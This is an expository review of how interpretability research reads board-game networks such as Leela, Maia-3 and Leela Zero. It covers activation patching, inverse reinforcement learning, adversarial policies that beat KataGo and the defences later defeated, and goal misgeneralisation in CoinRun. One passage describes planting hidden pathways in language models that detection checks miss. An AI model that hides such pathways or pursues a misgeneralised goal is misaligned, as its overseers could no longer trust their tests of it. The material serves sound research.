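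The second row shows the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves land. Using the largest effect makes the gap between 0.55 and 1.88 more impressive.

The single attention weight in the third row carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square (h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information backward in time. The heads in the last row follow the legal moves of a particular piece. Out of 360 heads, they found 22 of this kind for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, so the damage was specific to the piece that would make the third move.

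A probe trained to predict the square where the third move lands reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Accuracy was this high partly because the puzzles were all ones the network had solved, and each had one clearly best continuation.

The look-ahead affects the value head too. Jenner and colleagues found similar results in the same experiments when they measured the estimated probability of winning instead of the probability of the move. The network's evaluation of these positions therefore depends partly on what could happen two moves later.

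The puzzles were selected, so these results don't show how often this happens in ordinary games. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, where removing the single attention weight had less effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights.

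### Calculation or pattern recognition?

A network could produce these results without working through any future moves. It might have learned that a knight check on g6 is strong when the king is trapped in the corner and a rook can reach the open file. To apply this pattern correctly, the network would still need information about whether the rook can use h4 and whether anything can block the check. Disrupting that information would make the knight move less likely whether the network was looking ahead or applying the pattern.

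The two explanations make different predictions about unfamiliar positions. Suppose a black bishop on d2 can retreat to h6 and block the rook's check. A player who calculates will see this even if the idea is new to them, whereas a network that relies on patterns would need to have seen something similar in training.

One reply is that there is no sharp boundary between memorised patterns and general procedures. A rule that works only for a king on h8 and a rook on h4 is a memorised pattern, but rules get closer to a general procedure as they cover more squares, pieces and kinds of attack. Leela's piece-movement heads work in many positions, so the network is probably somewhere between the two.

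*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle, while the seventh move seemed close to the limit of what the network could represent. The size of the effect depended heavily on which moves landed on the same square. Head 12 in layer 12 was important at all of these distances, which suggests that the network reuses the same mechanism at each depth.

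Cruz also tested positions where the network was split between two good lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. A program that compares continuations would be expected to behave this way, but two competing patterns could have the same effect.

The results for the opponent's moves fit less well with step-by-step calculation. When the opponent's reply landed on a square where no other move in the line landed, patching that square never had much direct effect, although probes could predict the reply. The replies in these puzzles may have been too obvious to need much computation. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The experiments are good evidence that Leela represents later moves and uses them, but not that it runs a general search.

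Researchers could test this more directly by training a new network with one type of forced checkmate left out of the value head's training data but kept in the policy head's. If the network looks ahead, the value head should still rate these positions as winning, because the network can predict the moves and evaluate the resulting position. Failure would be evidence against look-ahead, but success would be harder to interpret because the two heads share most of their layers, so the value head could benefit from a pattern that the policy head had learned.

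### When later layers override the solution

Even if a network represents the right continuation, it may not play it. Sandmann and colleagues studied this in the same Leela network by reading a policy from every layer. To do so, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the policy head. They then let these policies play one another:

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
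|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Layers 5 to 10 add little, and more than half of the total gain comes after layer 11. The steady improvement suggests that the readings are meaningful, even though the policy head was never trained on activations from the middle of the network.

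In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final policy. In 87.3% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually preferred a quiet move. When the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles, they got similar results. Removing the single attention weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved.

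Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves too strongly. To test this, they changed the activations after layer 13 by adding a vector that made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Random vectors of the same size helped much less.

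This is good evidence that a preference for safety can suppress a winning move, but weaker evidence that it did so in each puzzle. With the same vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of the vector's effect was to make the network more aggressive, which is usually right in a puzzle.

The training objective does not seem to be the cause. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on these puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. If the positions had come up in training, the policy head would have learned to play that move. A safe move is probably better in most of the positions that did come up, and the network favored safe moves in these exceptions too.

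### Splitting Leela into sparse features

These experiments tested squares, heads and concepts that researchers had chosen in advance. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, instead approximated every layer of BT4, a newer Leela network, with a layer of many thousands of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. They examined the positions that activated a feature most strongly, guessed what it represented and wrote a rule to test the guess. The test's precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and its recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

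| What the feature seems to represent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A position the network values above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| A threat of immediate checkmate by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simple features fit their rules much better than the tactical ones do. Low recall may mean that each feature covers only some of the cases and that other features cover the rest.

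Lin and colleagues then tested what the features do in a position where White's queen can checkmate by capturing on h7. A white bishop on d3 supports the queen, and a black rook defends g7 but not h7. The network gave the checkmating move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly preferred a pawn capture.

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features from carrying the bishop's influence from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
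| Subtract twice the normal contribution of these features | 0.7% |
| Copy the "defended by the opponent's rook" feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |

The last two rows support each other, because removing the feature had nearly the same effect as removing the real pawn. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network missed the mate because it overvalued a defensive role of this pawn. The 0.7% result is less convincing. Subtracting a feature's contribution once removes it, but subtracting it twice reverses it, and the reversed contribution may not occur in any real position.

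To see whether this separation between moves is typical, they listed the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two top-rated moves in many positions. On average, the two lists shared 7.05% of their combined features. The overlap was 1.63% when the network was confident and 8.39% when it rated the two moves similarly. In confident positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, and those for the other move by 1.8%. The network therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel. Its design encourages this, because the policy head scores each move using only the squares where the move starts and ends.

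### Ladders in Leela Zero

Patching can also isolate a concept in a convolutional network. In Go, a ladder breaker is a defender's stone that makes a ladder fail. The self-play network Leela Zero gives the move that continues a ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, averaged over 50 pairs of boards.

Much of this difference passes through channel 118, one of the 256 grids of activations that each block produces. Copying this channel in the first five blocks from a board with a breaker to a board without one produces 79.9% of the full change in the move's log probability. The copy replaces only 1,805 numbers but lowers the typical probability from about 40% to 6%. The next most important channel produces 15.7% of the change.

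Channel 118 seems to mark stones that would break a ladder in one direction, and other directions seem to have similar channels. The channel looks almost the same if one of the attacker's stones moves so that there is no longer a ladder, so it isn't a ladder detector, and other parts of the network must recognise the ladder itself.

Repeating this experiment on earlier versions of Leela Zero could show whether the channel was missing at first or existed before the policy head used it.

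### A skill input is not a training stage

Maia-3 is a chess transformer that imitates human players. Its input includes an Elo rating, so the same network can predict the moves of a beginner or an expert. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, kept all its weights fixed and raised this rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. At each step, he removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the important heads:

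D = Σ ℓ · m(ℓ) / Σ m(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the number of a layer, and m(ℓ) adds up the sizes of the changes from removing each head in that layer.

For forks that attack the king and queen at once, the average moved deeper at every step. From 700 to 2500, it moved 0.52 layers deeper for forks by pawns and rooks, 0.55 for bishops and 0.88 for knights. It shifted less for other moves. Even for blunders, it moved about 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper while they became less likely, so growing confidence in a move cannot explain the whole effect.

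D can rise even if the early layers contribute as much as before. Suppose removing heads changes the score by 0.6 in layer 2 and 0.2 in layer 6, which gives D = 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 0.6 and layer 2 stays the same, D rises to 4. Litman found something similar in Maia-3, where one head in layer 2 made a roughly constant contribution to forks, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became much more important for knight forks.

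The network at 700 Elo is the fully trained network predicting a weak human's move, so these results don't show how abilities develop during training. It already contains everything it needs to predict a strong player's move. An early self-play checkpoint has different weights, may lack those abilities altogether, and makes its own mistakes rather than human ones. Litman's method would work on a series of checkpoints, but the result could be quite different.

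### When an edit leaves the normal range

All these experiments assume that the edited network still works in its usual way. Suppose a layer has two activations, which in real positions always form a point within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal. But combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the normal range at a distance of 1.41. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this kind of mixing can produce points outside the normal range for almost any shape the range might have.

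Sometimes the unusual part of an edited activation doesn't matter, because it has no effect on later layers. In what Grant and colleagues call pernicious cases, the edit triggers a pathway that real inputs never activate. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, even though the network doesn't normally work that way.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, made sure ordinary test inputs never activated them, and ran 1.4 million edits. On one of the two tasks, flagging the edits furthest from normal activations as misleading did worse than guessing, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for two common measures of distance.

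Liu and Chen got better results with a different check. They limited each later neuron to the range it has in normal runs with the same output, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This identified most misleading edits when individual neurons had left their range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. The check found almost no misleading edits in unmodified versions of three of the models, so such edits may be uncommon in practice. Researchers have not established how common they are in board-game networks.

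Some of the experiments on Leela are more exposed to this problem than others. Jenner and colleagues take their patches from a legal board that is nearly the same as the original, so the patched values should stay fairly close to normal. Setting a component to zero is riskier because zero is typically outside the normal range, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes. That paper describes using values from other inputs instead. The choice of input still matters, since *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of altering the input also push a model outside its normal range.

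Removing a single piece from the board can fail to show its effect if another piece does the same job, and ablating a single network component has the same limitation. Lin and colleagues found this with the bishop's influence on h7, which was spread over several layers of the network.

### Following a concept through training

There appears to be no published experiment that patches or ablates the activations of a board-game network at successive stages of self-play. The closest is Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, who intervened in the search. They trained AlphaZero-style networks for 9×9 Gomoku (five in a row) and 19×19 Go, and kept checkpoints after 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds. In some training runs, a rule-based guide restricted the search's choice of move whenever there was an urgent threat. They could also switch the guide on or off during testing. The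 table shows how often the final networks made a necessary defensive move:

| Guide in training | Guide in testing | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| On | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| On | On | 100% | 99.6% |

The middle row shows that the networks learned something from the guide that they kept without it. The difference was absent before training and appeared over the checkpoints. But in a separate comparison, the advantage was 17.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of defence and only 1.3 on new ones, so most of what the networks learned was tied to particular patterns. The experiment shows how training changed play, but not which activations were responsible.

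To find out when a concept begins to affect the value head, researchers could combine its shared starting weights and fixed test positions with patching. Take the Othello concept "the opponent can capture a corner next move". The experiment needs pairs of real positions, A and B, where the concept is true only in A, and the two have similar disc counts, mobility and numbers of corners held. At every checkpoint, the researchers would fit a new probe for the concept in each layer. If w is the probe's list of weights, they could then change only the part of A's activations that the probe reads:

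z′ = z_A + w · (wᵀz_B - wᵀz_A) / ‖w‖²

The probe now gives the same prediction for z′ as for B, while everything it does not read stays as it was in A. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers record how much v rises. As a control, they would move the activations by the same distance in random directions. Invented results for one layer might look like this:

| Training step | Probe accuracy | Rise in v | Change in v for the control |
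|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16,000 | 85% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 32,000 | 90% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 64,000 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.03 |

In this example, a probe can read the concept by step 16,000, but the concept does not clearly affect the evaluation until sometime between steps 16,000 and 32,000. Relying on the probe alone would have dated the network's use of the concept too early.

If v barely rises, the probe may simply be reading a different copy of the information from the one the value head uses. The researchers should therefore also patch all the activations around the threatened corner. If this changes v but the narrower edit doesn't, the probe has probably missed the relevant direction. They should also check that later neurons stay within their normal range, since an edit could be harmless at one checkpoint and misleading at another. Because evaluations become more confident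 during training, they should compare the rise in v with the typical spread of v at the same checkpoint.

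## Why behaviour does not settle what a network values

Interventions require access to a network's activations, but anyone can study the moves a program plays. However, moves are weaker evidence of how the network evaluates positions, because very different evaluations can lead to the same moves.

### Evaluations that choose the same moves

Take a program that looks one move ahead. It evaluates the position sₐ after each legal move a, from its own point of view, and plays the move with the highest value:

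a* = argmax v(sₐ)

Replacing each move's value v with g(v), where g is any strictly increasing function, keeps the moves in the same order, so the program plays exactly as before. Three moves might have values of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 in one program and -0.90, 0.00 and 0.90 in another. Both programs play the third move, although the choice hardly matters according to the first program's values and decides the game according to the second's.

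Traditional game-tree search doesn't help tell the two apart. It takes the highest value on the program's turns and the lowest on the opponent's, so only the ranking of the values at the ends of the tree affects which move it chooses.

MCTS reveals somewhat more because it averages values. In this invented example, the search has evaluated two positions below each move:

| | Values of v | Average of v | Average of v³ |
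|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.9 and -0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Move B | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Cubing keeps all values in the same order, so a program that looked one move ahead would always choose the same move with v as with v³. But averaging the values ranks move B higher with v and move A higher with v³.

Even the overall scale of the network's values affects which moves MCTS explores. In the earlier example with two legal moves, the second scored 0.50 and the first 0.36, so the next simulation followed the second. If all the network's values were half as large, the second would score 0.30 and the first 0.31, and the simulation would follow the first. Halving the exploration constant c as well would keep the choice the same.

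An observer must know the priors, c and the number of simulations to use this information. It also fades in long searches, because most visits below a move go to the best replies. The average then approaches the value of a single line of play, and the search behaves more like a traditional search.

### Inferring a reward from play

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward a player is pursuing from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described all the rewards for which a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal. If the policy chooses a₁ in state s, then for every other action a the reward must satisfy

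Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P is the probability that an action leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the expected total reward from s′ under the policy. A reward of 0 everywhere makes both sides 0, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore needed another rule to choose among the rewards that fit, and looked for a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

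Less trivial rewards can be impossible to tell apart too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) credits Ng, Harada and Russell with proving in 1999 that the following change, called potential-based shaping, never alters which policies are optimal:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

Φ can be any function of the position. γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards and is 1 in this example. Suppose that in Othello, Φ is 0.5 times Black's lead in corners during the game and 0 once the game is over. Black then receives a bonus of 0.5 for taking a corner. If Black keeps that one corner and wins, Φ drops from 0.5 to 0 at the end, so the final reward is 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 and the total is 1, the same as without the bonus. Someone who saw only perfect play could not tell whether Black was receiving bonuses for corners.

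How often a player chooses each action reveals more about its reward than which actions are optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that an observer who sees only the optimal actions cannot rule out any reward that makes the same actions optimal. If the player instead chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, the only changes to the reward that the observer cannot detect are potential-based shaping and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that observing a similar kind of player pursue the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

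These results matter little for a self-play network's reward, because its programmers wrote the reward. A bonus for corners would also be visible in the value head's output. After Black had taken a corner, an accurate estimate of Black's future reward would be 0.5 lower than without the bonus, because Black would already have received the bonus and would have to give it back at the end of the game.

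The network's learned evaluation estimates how likely a win is from a given position. Knowing that a win is worth +1 does not reveal those estimates, and the network's moves mainly constrain their order.

### When the player's reasoning is also unknown

All of these results assume that the player chooses well, or at least makes mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a player as a pair (p, R), where the planner p turns the reward R into a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, since a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward.

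A player who tries to win and always chooses the best move for winning behaves the same as one who tries to lose but always chooses the worst move for losing. Watching more games cannot tell them apart, because they would make the same move in every position.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour does not solve the problem, because the simplest pairs of planner and reward include absurd ones, such as a planner that ignores its reward. A realistic account of human goals and biases takes much longer to write down. This simplicity argument is less rigorous than their proof, since simplicity depends on the language of the description. But swapping "win" for "lose" adds very little length in any ordinary language. They conclude that observers need assumptions about the reward or the planner that behaviour cannot supply.

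A self-play program's code supplies most of the information needed to infer values from behaviour, namely the reward, the training targets and the search rule. The problem of inferring values from behaviour alone applies fully to human players and partly to Go programs such as FineArt, whose developers have not published the code. A weaker version applies to the raw policy head, which can choose a bad move even when the value head rates the position correctly. The Hex program's moves on dead cells were similarly ambiguous, because they could reflect either ignorance or indifference to a quick win.

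### Two Othello evaluators and the position that separates them

Consider two programs that look one move ahead and score the resulting position with

f = w × corner lead + 0.1 × mobility lead

Both leads are the player's total minus the opponent's. Program A uses a corner weight w of 1.0 and program B uses 0.3. In each test position, one move takes a corner and the other doesn't:

| Position | Mobility lead after the corner move | Mobility lead after the other move | A's scores | B's scores |
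|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.1 and 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| 2 | -2 | -4 | 0.8 and -0.4 | 0.1 and -0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.1 |
| 4 | -3 | 2 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.0 and 0.2 |

Both programs take the corner in positions 1 to 3, so an observer who saw only these moves could not tell that one program gives corners more than three times as much weight as the other. In position 4, A takes the corner and B does not.

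A program takes the corner if w is greater than 0.1 times the number of moves of mobility it gives up. In the first three positions it gives up at most two moves, so every program with w above 0.2 takes the corner in all three, and a thousand more positions like them would not distinguish these programs. In position 4 taking the corner means giving up five moves, so only programs with w above 0.5 take it. Positions that require giving up three, four, seven or eight moves would narrow the range of w further.

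A program's choices cannot show the scale of its weights, whichever positions are tested. A program with weights of 3.0 and 0.3 always makes the same choices as A, but its scores are three times as large, so reading the scores for one position is enough to tell the two apart. Correlated features pose a different problem, because different weights then produce almost the same scores.

### A superhuman program with a badly wrong evaluation

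KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains by self-play much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during search. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

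Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, but a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. They then attacked this protected version and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring.

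| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

The first two rows are for the version with the passing rule. Without the rule, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

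The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by being better at Go. KataGo's own estimates show the fault more directly. For most of a typical lost game, its value head put KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For comparison, when the leading Korean player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in a game in July 2026, Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

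The weakness also varied over training. Wang and colleagues found that the attack on the final network worked well on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack that beat the early checkpoint did not work well on the later ones. A set of test positions that exposes one checkpoint's errors may therefore miss those of another.

KataGo's evaluations can still be accurate in ordinary games. Its value head predicted the result far better in self-play games than in games against the attack. The attack shows that a network with a long record of superhuman results can still make extreme errors in positions that ordinary games rarely reach.

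### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first, part of KataGo's training since December 2022, started a small share of self-play games from hand-made ring positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from judging stones by their immediate surroundings. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

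| Defended program | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, with ring positions in training | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The transformer's higher figure rules out convolution as the only cause, but it doesn't prove that the design is more vulnerable, because the transformer was a weaker player than KataGo. The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

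The defences did make attacks harder. An adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536 visits according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. One adversary trained against the nine-round network won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

In another attack on the December 2023 network, KataGo gave up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. This attack involved no ring, and the adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

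Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the flaw, because a program whose only opponent shares its habits may never explore the positions that would correct a mistaken way of judging whether stones are safe. This explanation is plausible and fits the flaw's appearance in several programs, but they did not test it by training a comparable program without self-play.

### Learning the wrong goal

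Researchers have found that agents trained on other kinds of game can succeed in training for the wrong reason. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where it earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays capable in new situations but pursues something other than the reward.

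No training level separated "reach the coin" from "go right", so the two goals are like the two Othello evaluators. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Later work has tried to produce or detect the separating cases more systematically:

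- *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) chooses training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal does badly where the two goals conflict, so training visits those levels more often.
- In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to pursue the coin correctly by continuing to train on the changed levels without any information about rewards there.
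- *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a readable decision tree. One tree revealed that the agent had not learned to find the goal in general, and the agent did get stuck when the goal or the obstacles moved.

The parallel with KataGo is only partial. KataGo misjudged whether its stones would survive, which is closer to what Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability, and its defeats do not suggest that it was pursuing anything other than a win. An Othello network that assigns a high value to corners may simply predict, rightly or wrongly, that they lead to wins, so the high value is no evidence that corners have become a goal in themselves.

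### What reading the value head settles

Researchers can address the problem of equivalent evaluations most directly by reading v from the value head instead of inferring it from the moves. This removes all uncertainty about order and scale for the positions they test, and it distinguishes program A from program B at the first position.

A value head's output can be clear and still wrong, as KataGo's was in the ring positions. The output also does not identify the features that produced it.

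The value head may also fail to explain the moves. Langosco and colleagues' agent had separate outputs for choosing actions and for estimating value, and the two learned different substitutes for the coin. In 950 images from the game, the coin's presence made no clear difference to the estimated value, which was much higher near the end of the level and highest when the agent stood at the end wall. To test whether the agent would stay there, they made the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked straight through, away from the position with the highest estimated value.

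In AlphaZero-style programs, the search links the policy and value outputs more closely, but they can still disagree, as they did in noughts and crosses and in the Leela puzzles. A claim about what the whole program prefers therefore needs evidence from both outputs and from play with search.

### Positions with known results

Exact solutions are available for late Othello positions and some small games, and they can show whether v is right. Grupen and colleagues checked the value head this way for noughts and crosses.

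For Othello, researchers could compare v with exact results in two groups of solved endgames, matched for mobility and disc count. The numbers below are invented averages for the player to move:

| Position | Exact result | Result when the checkpoint plays itself | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corner ahead | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Corners equal | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Compared with perfect play, this checkpoint overrates an extra corner. Its estimate is 0.25 too high in the first row and only 0.02 too high in the second. Yet the estimate is almost right for the checkpoint's own games (middle column), presumably because a player at that level often fails to hold on to a good position when the opponent has a corner. The value head learned from such games, so whether the 0.65 is a mistake depends on whether it is compared with those games or with perfect play.

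Comparing the value head's output with the exact result shows what the checkpoint has yet to learn about Othello, and comparing it with the average self-play result shows how well the head has learned its training target. Playing 200 games from each position, with some randomness in the moves, would estimate that average to within about 0.14. Self-play also works in openings, where solving the position exactly is impractical.

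Knowing the exact result of a position removes nearly all doubt about whether the network judged it correctly, but reveals little about why the network made an error. An Othello network that seems to overrate corners, for example, may be overrating the stable discs that usually come with them. Exact results are also limited to win, draw or loss, so they cannot show whether one winning position deserves a higher estimate than another.

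### Choosing positions where explanations disagree

When two explanations of v fit equally well, researchers can search for positions where their predictions differ most, as in the fourth position of the Othello example. If one predicts 0.7 and the other 0.0, even a noisy reading will usually favour one.

These tests can only distinguish between explanations that somebody has proposed. Langosco and colleagues could use a passable wall to separate "go right" from "go to the wall" because they had thought of both. Players and professionals had used KataGo for years after its release in 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its misjudgement of rings. Go experts drawing up a list of hypotheses would probably have left this misjudgement out.

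Training an adversary avoids the need for a list of positions to test, because the adversary searches for any position where the program goes wrong. But it finds only errors that cost games, and a program that beats one adversary may still lose to another. KataGo's network of May 2023, which had ring positions in its training, won all 50 test games against the original adversary using just 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network playing with 4,096 visits per move.
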